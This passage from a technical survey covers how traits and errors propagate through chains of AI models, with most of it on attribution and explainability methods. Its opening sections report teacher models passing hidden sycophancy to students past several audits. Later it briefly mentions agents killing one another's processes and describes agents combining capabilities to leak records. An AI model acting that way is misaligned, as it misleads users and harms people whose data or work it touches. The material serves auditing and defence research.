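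The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. In several of the 17 combinations, the animals the student named hardly changed. Someone who knew where to look could also partly see the judges' bias, because the judges favoured invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, or numbers of a certain size.

### Can anyone find the responsible data?

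Influence functions rank training examples, so they are a poor fit for a dataset in which every example came from the same biased teacher. Hadley and Gultepe point out that even a correct ranking would leave the link between the numbers and the behaviour unclear. They looked for the trait in the gradients of the loss on the training data, which influence functions use. For steered teachers, the average gradient pointed partly along the steering vector, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama, but they found no sign of the trait for prompted teachers. They also found no sign of it in the model's activations on the data for either kind of teacher, so the SAE embeddings that help researchers read other datasets would probably miss it too.

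Hu and colleagues search instead for one instruction that explains the whole dataset. For prompts *x* and replies *y*, they look for the system prompt *s* that minimises

$$\text{average of }-\log p(y\mid x,s)$$

under the original model. With enough unfiltered data, the minimum is at the teacher's own prompt, because no other prompt matches the teacher's probabilities as closely. Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so their method, SALVE, first fits 128 artificial tokens that make the replies as likely as possible. It then asks the model to state its system prompt, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

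SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A language model that proposed and refined prompts after seeing examples and scores never named it. SALVE also worked on the pairs chosen by logit-linear selection. For almost every student model, at least one recovered prompt let a separate model guess the hidden trait, and random pairs almost never gave such a prompt. But the researchers had planted all of these effects, and a single prompt may describe only the strongest one. Some of the recovered text was also invented, such as a warning about carbs in a prompt about sycophancy.

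No method found every kind of trait. Madl could detect a preference for a particular word by scanning the trained student for tokens that had become unusually likely. Sycophancy was harder to detect. Students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy when the loss excluded the words that signal agreement and correction, and four different audits missed it in two model families.

### Visible data with unexpected effects

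Emergent misalignment is a different problem, because someone reading the training data can see that it contains insecure code but can't tell that a model trained on it will endorse extremist politics. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more readily to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. A model trained on bad medical tutoring is therefore more likely to give bad financial tutoring than to write bad medical summaries.

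The effect also depends on the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst examples differ from model to model. Attribution methods could find the worst examples for a given model, so these methods are more useful here than for lists of numbers. A label such as "harmful" can't do this, because it is the same for every model.

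### What to record besides the data

Madl concludes that checks of the finished model can miss traits like sycophancy, so for those traits developers have to rely on records of the training pipeline. The records should identify the exact checkpoint that wrote each example and the model that checkpoint was fine-tuned from, since a product name doesn't show whether teacher and student share a starting point. They should also include the teacher's system prompt, any steering and the sampling settings.

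For each filter, a developer should save the rule or model that applied it and the examples it rejected, since an investigator can't see what the filter favoured without them. For each grader, the developer should save the checkpoint, the instructions and the score of every attempt, including those that lost. The developer should also save the student's starting checkpoint, adapter settings and system prompt, because they can determine whether a trait appears.

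With these records, an investigator can rerun the pipeline with a different writer, filter or grader and compare the resulting students. A simpler first test is to train a model from another family on the same data. If that model doesn't pick up the behaviour, a hidden signal tied to the original model becomes more likely. If it does, the cause could be visible content or a hidden signal that works across model families, like the one in the sycophantic preference pairs.

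## Why can explanations of each model fail to explain the system?

The records of a training pipeline can show where a model's habits came from. Once the model is part of a product, its outputs may go to other models, and an investigator has to explain what the models produce together. Combining separate explanations of each model can fail to explain the joint result, even when every explanation is correct. Two pipelines small enough to work out by hand show how this happens.

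### Two small pipelines

Suppose models A and C each read the input features *x* and *y*, and model B adds their outputs:

$$A=3x+y,\qquad C=-3x+y,\qquad B=A+C=2y$$

Changing *x* has no effect on the final result, because raising *x* by 1 adds 3 to A and takes 3 from C. But in both A and C, a change in *x* has three times the effect of an equal change in *y*, so someone who read only the explanations of A and C would probably conclude that *x* matters most to the final result.

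This mistake is easy to make because charts of feature importance often show the average size of an effect without its sign. But knowing the signs isn't enough. If B subtracted C from A, the result would be 6*x* and *y* would have no effect, even though A and C would be unchanged. An investigator who knows both the signs and the connections can get the right answer with existing methods. For example, a feature's Shapley value in a sum of models is the sum of its Shapley values in each model. If the features are independent and *x* is 2 above its average, *x* has a Shapley value of 6 in A and −6 in C, which add up to 0 in B.

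In another pipeline, B has a single input *a*, which comes from a model upstream:

$$B=\min(1,\,2a)$$

B's output rises with a slope of 2 until *a* reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. A researcher who tests B by itself, on values spread evenly from 0 to 1, will find an average slope of 1 and report that *a* matters. But if the upstream model sends only values above 0.6, B's output is always 1 and the slope is 0.

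Shapley values change in the same way. When *a* is 0.8, B's output is 1. The average output over evenly spread inputs is 0.75, so *a* gets credit for the remaining 0.25. Over the inputs that the pipeline supplies, the average is 1, so *a* gets no credit.

The researcher's explanation of B is correct for the test inputs but wrong for the pipeline. It can also go out of date without any change to B. For example, if someone retrains the upstream model and its outputs now fall between 0.2 and 0.4, the slope becomes 2. (Improving the upstream model can even make the whole system worse, if later models depended on its old outputs.) The remedy is to record the inputs B receives in use and repeat the analysis on them. The same problem can arise with language models, such as when a researcher studies a summariser using journalists' articles but the product only gives it reports from another model.

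### Three problems in real systems

Real systems are harder to analyse than these pipelines, where every output is a number and each model runs once. Zhu and colleagues accept that existing methods work well on single components, but describe three problems with combining the results.

Explanations of each model can fail to explain the system because they use incompatible units. After a failure, an investigator might have a map of the pixels that most affected an image model, a list of the words to which a language model gave most weight, and a log of the tools that the system used. The investigator can't tell from these whether the system misread the image or chose the wrong tool. Counterfactual tests can provide a common unit. The investigator can rerun the task with the image model's output corrected, then with the choice of tool corrected, and compare how much each correction raises the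 success rate.

Errors can also surface many steps after they occur. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a perception error at step *t* limits the system's reasoning at *t* + 2, affects its choice of tool at *t* + 4 and causes a failure at *t* + 7. Suppose an agent misreads a price of $1,000 as $100 at step 1, draws up a budget at step 3, makes a booking at step 5 and has its payment rejected at step 8. Every decision after step 1 may be reasonable given the agent's notes, so an explanation of step 8 alone would show nothing wrong with its reasoning. The investigator has to trace the wrong price through the notes and files that carried it between steps.

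Third, a product may handle many requests at once, which mixes their records together. Zhu and colleagues point out that after a failure, someone may have to search thousands of component explanations to work out which request failed and whether the cause was a bad decision or competition for shared resources. Labelling every record with its request would separate them, but that would not be enough in a case like the Mythos 5 agents that killed one another's processes, because the cause of one agent's failure was in another agent's records.

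Zhu and colleagues also argue that Shapley values, which suit a classifier's input features, can't assign credit within a pipeline. The formula needs a result for every subset of the components, and most subsets can't do the task at all. A planner, for example, can't plan without information about its surroundings. The objection is only partly right, because the formula still gives an answer if failures count as zero. If a system succeeds only when all four of its components are present, each gets a quarter of the credit. That division is fair, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which component to improve. Swapping a component for a weaker one, instead of removing it, gives a more useful comparison because the system can still run.

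### Can a system be reduced to its parts?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of these systems "cannot be reduced to the sum of component-level explanations". They are right if "the sum" means a list of separate explanations, as *x* in the first pipeline shows. A much stronger claim would be that the parts of a system don't determine what it does. The small pipelines don't support that claim, because anyone who knows A, C and the rule for B can work out that the result is 2*y*.

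The same is true of larger systems. The components, their connections, the stored state (such as memory and files) and the inputs together determine what the software does. If the language models choose their words partly at random, as they usually do, these determine how likely each outcome is. When explanations of the components fail to explain the system, either they leave something out or they take too much work to combine.

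Philosophers have long debated similar claims under the name *emergence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* divides accounts of emergence into weak ones, which are compatible with the view that basic physical facts fix everything else, and strong ones, which are not. C. D. Broad gave a strong account in 1925, in which a property of a whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes.

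Carroll and Parola (2024) point out in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* that a strong account of emergence requires the theory of the parts to be wrong or incomplete when applied to the whole. For an AI system, this would mean that someone could reproduce every component, connection and input exactly and still get the wrong behaviour. Zhu and colleagues present no such case. Carroll and Parola also describe a weaker kind, "incompressible" emergence, in which the parts fully determine the whole but the relation between them is too complex for a short formula. This better describes a large agent system, whose behaviour may be impossible to predict without running it.

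Most scientists use "emergence" in a weak sense, according to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025). In *Aggregativity*, Wimsatt (1997) says scientists usually consider a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, and he argues that this is consistent with reduction. One sign of such a property is that rearranging the parts changes it. A pipeline uses as much electricity as its models use in total, whatever order they run in, but its answer usually depends on the order. For example, a pipeline that decides on a loan and then summarises the file can't replace one that summarises the file first and uses the summary to decide.

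Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a measurable version of "more than the sum of its parts". They divide the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about an outcome *Y* into four amounts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{redundant}+\text{unique}_1+\text{unique}_2+\text{synergistic}$$

Information from two sources is redundant if it is available from either one, unique if it is available from only one, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task.

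Suppose two models each output a 0 or a 1 at random, and a third outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. We need both random outputs to predict the third model's output any better than chance, so all the information about it is synergistic. A system can therefore be emergent by this definition and still be simple enough to explain in one sentence.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied tests of this kind to groups of ten agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the group learned only whether the total was above or below a hidden target. The tests found synergy, but synergy alone did not predict which groups did well. These results show that analyzing the agents one at a time would miss something, but they don't show whether analyzing the agents and the feedback together would be enough. The answer can also depend on what the researcher counts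 as a part, which in a language model could be a neuron or a whole layer.

A related objection from systems theory is that breaking a multi-agent system into separate factors obscures its collective behaviour, such as a bias that no member shows alone. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) reply in *Towards a Science of Collective AI* that biologists study individual genes to understand living things, and that researchers need to identify the factors before they can see how these interact. This is a good reason to begin with the parts, provided researchers then test them in combination.

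### Safe components in unsafe systems

The dispute has practical consequences for safety testing, because developers often approve components one at a time. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents may be able to do something forbidden together even when neither can do it alone. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule. Each agent has one capability, and under the rule the two together produce the third, which is forbidden. For example, one agent may be able to read customer records but not send anything, and another may be able to send emails but not read the records. If they can exchange messages, they can leak the records.

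Spera also shows how to calculate what the pair can do. The method starts with all the capabilities the agents have between them, applies every rule whose conditions those capabilities meet, adds the resulting capabilities, and repeats until nothing new appears. A computer can do this quickly. So the agents' capabilities and the rules are enough to find the danger, even though the safety of each agent doesn't imply the safety of the pair. But someone has to write down the rules beforehand, and no one has a complete list of what language models can do with each other's outputs.

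In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in an agent's *harness*, the software around its language model. Some agents update their own harness as they gain experience, by adding memories, rewriting prompts or creating tools. For example, an update to the prompt might add Bob to a group of authorised users, while an update to the memory adds a bank account that the group can access. Bob gains access to the account only if both updates are made.

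The researchers kept the language model, Qwen3-32B, fixed and made no attempt to attack the agent. For each pair of updates, they tested the original harness, each update alone and both together. They counted a failure only if the first three versions were safe, the single updates left the agent as useful as before, and the combination broke a safety rule. They then did the same for sets of three updates, keeping only those in which every single update and every pair was safe:

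| Benchmark | Failures with two updates | Failures with three updates |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The rates vary too much to say how common such failures are, and the highest comes from only 11 cases. But the 18 failures with three updates show that testing every pair isn't enough either. These results are evidence against approving updates separately, but they don't show that the failures were unpredictable. Anyone who read both of Bob's updates and the access rule could have seen the problem.

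### The cost of combining explanations

Reading everything together soon becomes impractical. If an agent has 10 memories, 10 prompts or skills and 10 tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine items of two or three different kinds. With 100 of each, there are 1.03 million. Riedl and Rosas face a similar limit because the full division of information becomes unworkable with six or more sources.

Even two models can be too many if the explanation has to cover every possible input. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied *voting ensembles*, in which several models receive the same input and the system combines their votes. They asked how long a computer would need to find five kinds of explanation for a prediction:

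- **Checking a sufficient reason.** A set of input features is a sufficient reason if keeping them at their present values guarantees the same prediction, whatever the other features are. The task is to check whether a given set has this property.
- **Minimum sufficient reason.** This is the smallest set that guarantees the prediction.
- **Minimum change required.** This is the smallest number of features that someone would have to change to get a different prediction.
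- **Counting completions.** Some features keep their present values while the others vary freely. The task is to find the share of all the resulting inputs that get the same prediction.
- **Shapley values.** These divide the credit for the prediction among the features.

In the table below, a problem is "easy" if some method solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means that no such method exists unless widely held assumptions such as P ≠ NP are false. A linear model here is a classifier that adds up weighted features and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold.

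| Explanation | One tree | A few trees | One linear model | Two linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Minimum change required | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Hard | Hard | Easy | Proved hard for five |
| Counting completions | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Shapley values | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |

This small example is based on Bassan and colleagues' proof for two linear models. Four features can each be on or off, and when on they are worth 4, 7, 9 and 15 points. Model F outputs yes if the total is below 19, and model G outputs yes if it is above 19. The ensemble outputs yes if at least one of them does. With every feature off, the total is 0, so F and the ensemble both output yes. The ensemble outputs no only if the total is exactly 19, which happens when only the features worth 4 and 15 points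 are on.

For F alone, this is easy to answer by switching on the features worth the most until the total reaches 19. The ensemble outputs no only if the total is exactly 19, so answering the question for the ensemble requires finding features that add up to that number. Here 4 and 15 do, and with four features there are only 16 combinations to try. With 60 features there are more than a billion billion. This is the subset-sum problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case.

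Trees behave differently because each one sorts all possible inputs into a limited number of leaves, or final branches. Each input lands in one leaf per tree, so a program can check combinations of leaves instead of individual inputs. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations, but ten such trees have up to 100 billion billion. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend that people who want explanations use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. Making the individual models smaller doesn't help in general if there are still many of them.

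These results are about voting, and they don't show that every pipeline is hard to explain. Suppose F and G passed on their raw scores instead of their votes. F's score is 18.5 minus the total and G's is the total minus 19.5, so a third model that added them would always get −1. The features cancel, like *x* in A and C, so the explanation is trivial. The hardness results do apply to *stacking* ensembles, in which a further model learns how to combine the votes, because that model could learn to take a simple majority.

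The results also don't show that combining language models makes them harder to explain. Language models are neural networks, and all five explanations are already hard to compute for a single neural network. A program can also easily merge several voting networks into one larger network, so explaining the ensemble is in the same complexity class as explaining one of its members. Bassan and colleagues measure only how long a computer needs to find an explanation, and a person might still not understand it.

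Approximate answers can still be possible when exact ones are hard to compute in the worst case. A program can often estimate Shapley values well from a sample of the combinations. Sampling is much less useful for finding rare failures. If exactly one setting of 60 features changed the ensemble's output, a million random tests would almost certainly miss it.

Zhang and colleagues avoid testing every combination in advance by using software that keeps a map of the memories, prompts and tools that might interact dangerously. When the harness changes, the software updates only the affected part of the map. Before the agent takes an action, the software checks only the combinations whose members are all active. On the three benchmarks, this left a failure rate of at most 1.27%, and the software ran a safety check on 20% to 34% of the agent's proposed actions.

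## How is a result traced through a chain of models?

An investigator who knows how a pipeline's models are connected can trace a result in two ways. *Attribution* divides the credit for the result among the original inputs or the components. *Intervention* means running counterfactual tests on the components. Researchers developed the main methods for ordinary predictive models between 2017 and 2022, and have since applied them to pipelines of language models.

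### Passing credit backwards

A bank may base a lending decision partly on a credit score and a fraud score from other companies' models. An applicant given an explanation of only the bank's model could learn that the credit score counted against them, but not what had lowered it. The usual methods would explain the whole pipeline by changing the original inputs and checking how the decision changes. That requires access to all three models, which companies rarely share.

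Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, let each company explain its own model and pass on the result. Their method, DeepSHAP (G-DeepSHAP in the published version), compares the applicant with a baseline, such as another applicant, and works backwards from the decision:

1. The bank calculates how much each input to its model, including the two outside scores, contributed to the difference between the applicant's result and the baseline's.
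2. The bank sends each company the credit for that company's score.
3. The company divides this credit among its own input features, in proportion to what each contributed to the difference in the score.
4. The company returns the divided credit, and the bank can explain its decision in terms of the original features.

Suppose the score *s* differs by Δ*s* between the applicant and the baseline, and feature *i* contributed $\phi_i$ of that difference. If the bank gives the score a credit of $c_s$, the feature receives

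$$c_i=c_s\,\frac{\phi_i}{\Delta s}$$

A feature that affects several scores gets the sum of its credits. In a longer chain, each company repeats the division for the models before its own, and at every stage the credits add up to the difference in the final result. The companies repeat the procedure with many baselines and average the results.

The rule gives the right answer for the pipeline where A = 3*x* + *y*, C = −3*x* + *y* and B adds them to get 2*y*. With a baseline of *x* = *y* = 0 and a case where *x* = *y* = 1, *x* gets a credit of 3 through A and −3 through C, which total 0, while *y* gets 1 through each, for a total of 2.

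The rule can go wrong when the final model isn't a simple sum. Let the score be *s* = 2*x* + *y*, and let the final model output 1 if *s* is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. With the same baseline and *x* = *y* = 1, the score rises from 0 to 3 and the output from 0 to 1. DeepSHAP gives the score all the credit for the change in output, then assigns 2/3 of it to *x* and 1/3 to *y*, because *x* supplied two of the score's three points. But *x* alone would raise the score only to 2 and *y* alone only to 1, leaving the output at 0 in both cases. The output changes only when both features are present, so the exact Shapley values are 1/2 each.

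The gap arises because DeepSHAP treats every point of *s* as equally valuable. The bank tells the company how much credit the whole change in the score deserves, but nothing about where the threshold lies. The propagated credit therefore stays the same when the threshold moves:

| The final model outputs 1 if | DeepSHAP (*x*, *y*) | Exact Shapley values (*x*, *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| *s* is at least 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
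| *s* is at least 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 0 |
| *s* is at least 3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

If the final output were proportional to *s*, each point would be worth the same and the two methods would agree. Chen and colleagues accept the bias that arises when it is not proportional, in exchange for speed.

The companies don't have to disclose their models, but they must agree on a common set of baselines. The bank reveals how much credit it gave each score, and the other companies reveal which features they use and how much each one contributed to this applicant's score. This could be enough to expose a very simple model. If the bank knew the applicant's *x* and *y*, it could work out both weights in *s* = 2*x* + *y* from a single explanation.

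Chen and colleagues tested DeepSHAP on real data about people with home equity loans, but simulated the companies. They divided 22 features among a fraud model, a credit model and a bank's model. An explanation of the bank's model alone showed mainly that the fraud and credit scores mattered. DeepSHAP showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment. To check the rankings, the researchers hid the five highest-ranked features and measured the change in the prediction. DeepSHAP did about as well as the best methods that had full access to all three models, and was several orders of magnitude faster. In a separate test on an image network that fed into a set of decision trees, it was about ten times faster than the alternatives.

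They recommend DeepSHAP for debugging, and exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions. Lending is a high-stakes decision, but nobody can run the exact methods when the models are secret, so a loan applicant may have to choose between an approximate explanation and none.

Choosing a baseline also means choosing which question to answer. When Chen and colleagues compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, they attributed much of his model-predicted mortality risk to his age and gender. When they compared him with other older men, gender no longer mattered and physical activity mattered much more.

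### Replacing a component instead of removing it

Researchers can also use the Shapley formula to divide the credit among the components themselves. Replacing components with a baseline, instead of removing them, answers Zhu and colleagues' objection that most subsets of a pipeline can't do the task. The formula doesn't require the components' contributions to add, which answers their other objection, that the contributions multiply.

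*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) divides the error in a bank's forecast of loan losses among three models, which predict defaults, the share of money lost after a default, and early repayment. The calculation leaves a model out by replacing its estimate with the actual figure, so every combination of models produces a valid forecast.

Ignoring early repayment, suppose a bank lent $100 million. Loans worth 2% of that defaulted, and the bank lost half the money in them, or $1 million. Its models had predicted 3% and 40%, for a loss of $1.2 million. Replacing the actual default rate with the predicted one adds $500,000 to the loss if it is done first and $400,000 if it is done second, for an average of $450,000. Replacing the share lost subtracts $200,000 if it is done first and $300,000 if it is done second, for an average of $250,000. The two averages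 add up to the forecast's error of $200,000, even though the loss is calculated by multiplying the default rate and the share lost. The total error is smaller than either average because the two errors partly cancelled out.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied replacement to language-model agents. They divided an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, all run by the small model Llama 3 8B. They then tested all 16 combinations of modules in which a stronger model could replace it. On algebra problems, the original agent had a success rate of 21.6%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model, upgrading only the planner lowered this to 18.4%. Upgrading the planner and the action module raised it to 63.2%, and upgrading reasoning as well raised it to 78.0%. Over all the maths problems, the planner's Shapley value was slightly positive,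 at 3.8 points, so testing only the single upgrade would have given a misleading picture of the planner's contribution.

The choice of baseline affected the rankings for some modules more than others. Yang and colleagues repeated a robotics test with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the baseline and checked whether each pair of stronger models stayed in the same order. The order held for 92% of pairs when the models were ranked as reasoning modules, but for only 58% when they were ranked as reflection modules, where chance would give 50%. The team also built agents from the modules with the highest values. These agents beat the best single model on four of seven kinds of task and matched it on two. On maths they scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% of an agent that used Qwen2.5 for every module, so a high average value doesn't guarantee that modules work well together.

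Researchers can test optional components by switching them off. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to an 8-billion-parameter model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the Shapley value was 17.7 points for tools and −2.9 for planning. On a set of 100 school maths problems, an agent with tools, reasoning and reflection scored 43%, and adding planning and memory lowered the score to 24%. *SkillShapley* (2026) computes Shapley values for the steps of a skill, a set of written instructions for an agent. Removing the steps with the highest Shapley values lowered performance faster than removing those ranked highest by leave-one-out tests.

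A Shapley value averages over many systems, including some that nobody plans to run. This suits a developer who doesn't know which systems a model will join, and *Compositional RL* (2026) uses the Shapley value to define a model's average usefulness across all the teams it might join. An engineer who maintains one fixed pipeline may learn more from testing the few replacements they could make. *llmSHAP* (2025) also points out that some of the guarantees behind the Shapley value can fail when a language model's outputs vary from run to run. For example, two interchangeable components could get different credit by chance.

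### Tracing errors to source data

An error can enter the data before it reaches the first model, when software joins tables, filters rows and turns words into numbers. One source row may end up in hundreds of training examples, so if a product's price is wrong, tracing the error to training examples would implicate every order for that product.

*Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) calculates Shapley values for the source rows instead. Its system, DataScope, records which source rows each training example depends on. If an example joins the order $a_1$ to the product *b*, DataScope gives it the formula $a_1 \cdot b$, which means the example disappears if either row is removed.

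Suppose two orders, $a_1$ and $a_2$, are for the same product, and a model classifies a test case correctly if it trains on at least one of the two resulting examples. Both examples need the product row, but each needs only one of the orders. If we add the three rows in every possible sequence, the product row completes the first example in four of the six sequences, and each order row does so in one. The product row's Shapley value is therefore 2/3, and each order's is 1/6.

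DataScope avoids retraining the real model for every subset of rows by substituting a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case from the most similar training examples. With this classifier and many common kinds of data preparation, it can compute exact Shapley values quickly. It was up to 10,000 times faster than methods that estimate the values by sampling, and was often better at finding bad data. But the values are exact only for the substitute, so it makes sense to correct the suspected rows and retrain the real model before concluding that those rows are at fault.

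### Credit for retrieved documents

Many language-model products use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a retriever selects documents and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. The answer often includes citations, but these don't show which documents affected it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes between whether a source could support a claim and whether it caused the claim. Comparing the source's text with the answer can settle only the first question.

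In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) compared the retriever's ranking of documents with the generator's use of each one. To measure use, they kept the original answer fixed, removed different combinations of documents and recalculated the probability of each token in the answer. They then used these probabilities to estimate each document's Shapley value. The method shows which documents support the answer the model gave, but not what the model would have written without them.

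The tests covered two retrievers and three generators, with ten documents per question. For between 16% and 77.5% of questions, depending on the models and the dataset, the retriever's first choice was not among the three documents that the generator used most. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the rate with one retriever was 77.5% when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and 40.5% when Gemma 3 12B did. An explanation of that retriever alone would not show this difference, because it would be the same in both systems.

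A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because the first document may not contain the answer. Randl and colleagues therefore also checked whether mismatches went with wrong answers. To measure alignment, they took the average retriever score of the documents the generator relied on and subtracted the average score of the others. They then divided this difference by the largest one that relying on the same number of documents could have produced. If four documents score 10, 8, 4 and 2 and the generator relies only on the second, the difference is 8 − 5.33 = 2.67. Relying on the first would have given 5.33, so the alignment is 0.5.

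Answers that contained a correct label had high alignment more than twice as often as low alignment on PopQA, and more than four times as often on a set of questions with several answers. This association doesn't show that better alignment would make answers more accurate. The documents also averaged only 50 to 90 words, so the results may not hold for long reports.

The value of a document also depends on the other documents retrieved with it. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, 2026) used questions about invented facts, so the generator couldn't answer from memory. Adding duplicates or paraphrases of a document made no significant difference, but adding documents of different kinds, such as news stories and blogs, raised the share of correct answers by 17% to 47%. A retriever that scores documents one at a time can't take this into account.

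Shapley values can share credit among the sources of an answer, but calculating them in full is too slow for a search engine. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes a faster method. It scores how well each source supports each key point, and values a group of sources by its best score on each point. If two sources score 0.9 and 0.6 on a point, the stronger one adds 0.9 when counted first and 0.3 when counted second, so it gets the average, 0.6. The weaker one adds 0.6 or nothing, so it gets 0.3. The method used less than 6% of the tokens of a full calculation. Its rankings had a correlation above 0.5 with the full calculation's, which is useful but far from exact. Because the method measures support, it could give credit to a document that had no effect on the generator.

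### Simulated repairs

Attribution divides credit for a system's behavior among its components, but an engineer usually wants to know which one to improve. Building a better version of every component to find out would be expensive. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, instead paid people to correct each component's output, fed the corrections back into the system and asked other people to judge the results.

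They studied an image captioner with three components. A visual detector listed words for the things in a picture, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chose the best one. People added and removed words in the detector's lists, removed captions that made no sense or read badly, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten. On 1,000 images, the repairs had these effects:

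| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the visual detector, which the designers had expected to be the best place to start. The language model had more room for improvement than its 3% gain suggests, because people could only remove its bad captions, not write better ones. Its weaknesses also limited the benefit of repairing the detector. Even a perfect reranker would have failed on about a fifth of the images, because none of the ten best captions for them was satisfactory.

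Some correct repairs made the captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When people removed that word, the language model gave a bear in glasses such a low probability that it wrote about a person instead. Correcting the detector's words for activities lowered the overall share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. A later component may depend on an earlier one's mistakes or be unable to use the correct information.

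The full set of repairs and judgments cost $1,850. The method works only if people can read and correct what the components pass to each other, which they can do in most pipelines that exchange text but not in those that exchange activations.

### Improvements that make a system worse

If a later model has adapted to an earlier one's mistakes, retraining it after each change to the earlier model may not solve the problem, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail*. They define a *self-defeating improvement* as a change that makes one model better at its own task but leaves a later model worse at its task, even after engineers retrain the later one.

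To find the possible causes, they divide the later model's error into parts. Let *v* be the earlier model and *w* the later one, and let *L(w, v)* be the expected error of the final result. Let $L^*$ be the lowest error that any system could achieve. Then let $w^\dagger$ be the best possible later model given the outputs of *v*, and $w_H$ the best of the type that the engineers use, such as linear classifiers. The excess error is

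$$L(w,v)-L^*=\underbrace{L(w^\dagger,v)-L^*}_{\text{upstream}}+\underbrace{L(w_H,v)-L(w^\dagger,v)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{L(w,v)-L(w_H,v)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

The upstream error comes from information that *v* does not pass on. It can rise when *v* gets better on average but worse on the cases that matter to *w*. The approximation error comes from choosing too simple a type of model. It rises if *v*'s new outputs are more accurate but no longer suit that type of model, for example because a straight line no longer separates them into the right classes. The estimation error comes from limited training data. It rises if the new outputs require a more complicated rule than *w* can learn from the available examples.

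Suppose the three parts are 4, 2 and 3 percentage points. If an improvement to *v* lowers the first to 3 but raises the second to 5, the total rises from 9 to 11. Retraining finds a new *w*, but it can't restore information that *v* no longer supplies or turn a linear classifier into a more flexible one.

With two earlier models, the upstream error also depends on how well they complement each other. For example, one fraud model might use spending patterns and be right 80% of the time, while another uses addresses and is right 90% of the time. Replacing the first with a copy of the second would raise the first model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, but the final model would no longer receive any information about spending patterns.

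Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of photographs. The first model estimates *disparity*, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right photographs. Nearby objects shift more, and depth is a constant divided by the disparity. If the constant is 100, a drop in disparity from 50 to 49 changes the depth from 2 metres to 2.04, while a drop from 2 to 1 changes it from 50 metres to 100. Training the model to minimise errors in depth therefore gives more weight to distant objects.

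The original model was trained in this way. When the researchers trained it to minimise errors in disparity instead, its average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained two kinds of detector on the new estimates. The scores below are average precision in three dimensions, where higher is better:

| Detector | Original disparity model | Improved disparity model | True disparities |
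|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Car detection probably suffered because most cars were far away, where the new upstream model was less accurate. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new model's estimates were better. But the detectors also trained on more distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier, and this seems to have made nearby ones harder to learn.

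To check this, Wu and colleagues trained the pedestrian detectors only on people within 20 metres. The improved disparity model then raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14, which supports the explanation for pedestrians. However, with the original disparity model, restricting the training data had lowered Point-RCNN's score from 34.42 to 30.53, so the improved disparity model only brought it back to about where it started.

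The last column of the table shows that simulated repairs can mislead. Replacing the disparity model's outputs with true disparities would greatly improve every detector, which suggests that the disparity model is worth improving. But a real improvement to that model made most of the detectors worse. Engineers can reduce this risk by also testing partial repairs that include the kinds of error a realistic new model would still make.

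### Repairs to language-model pipelines

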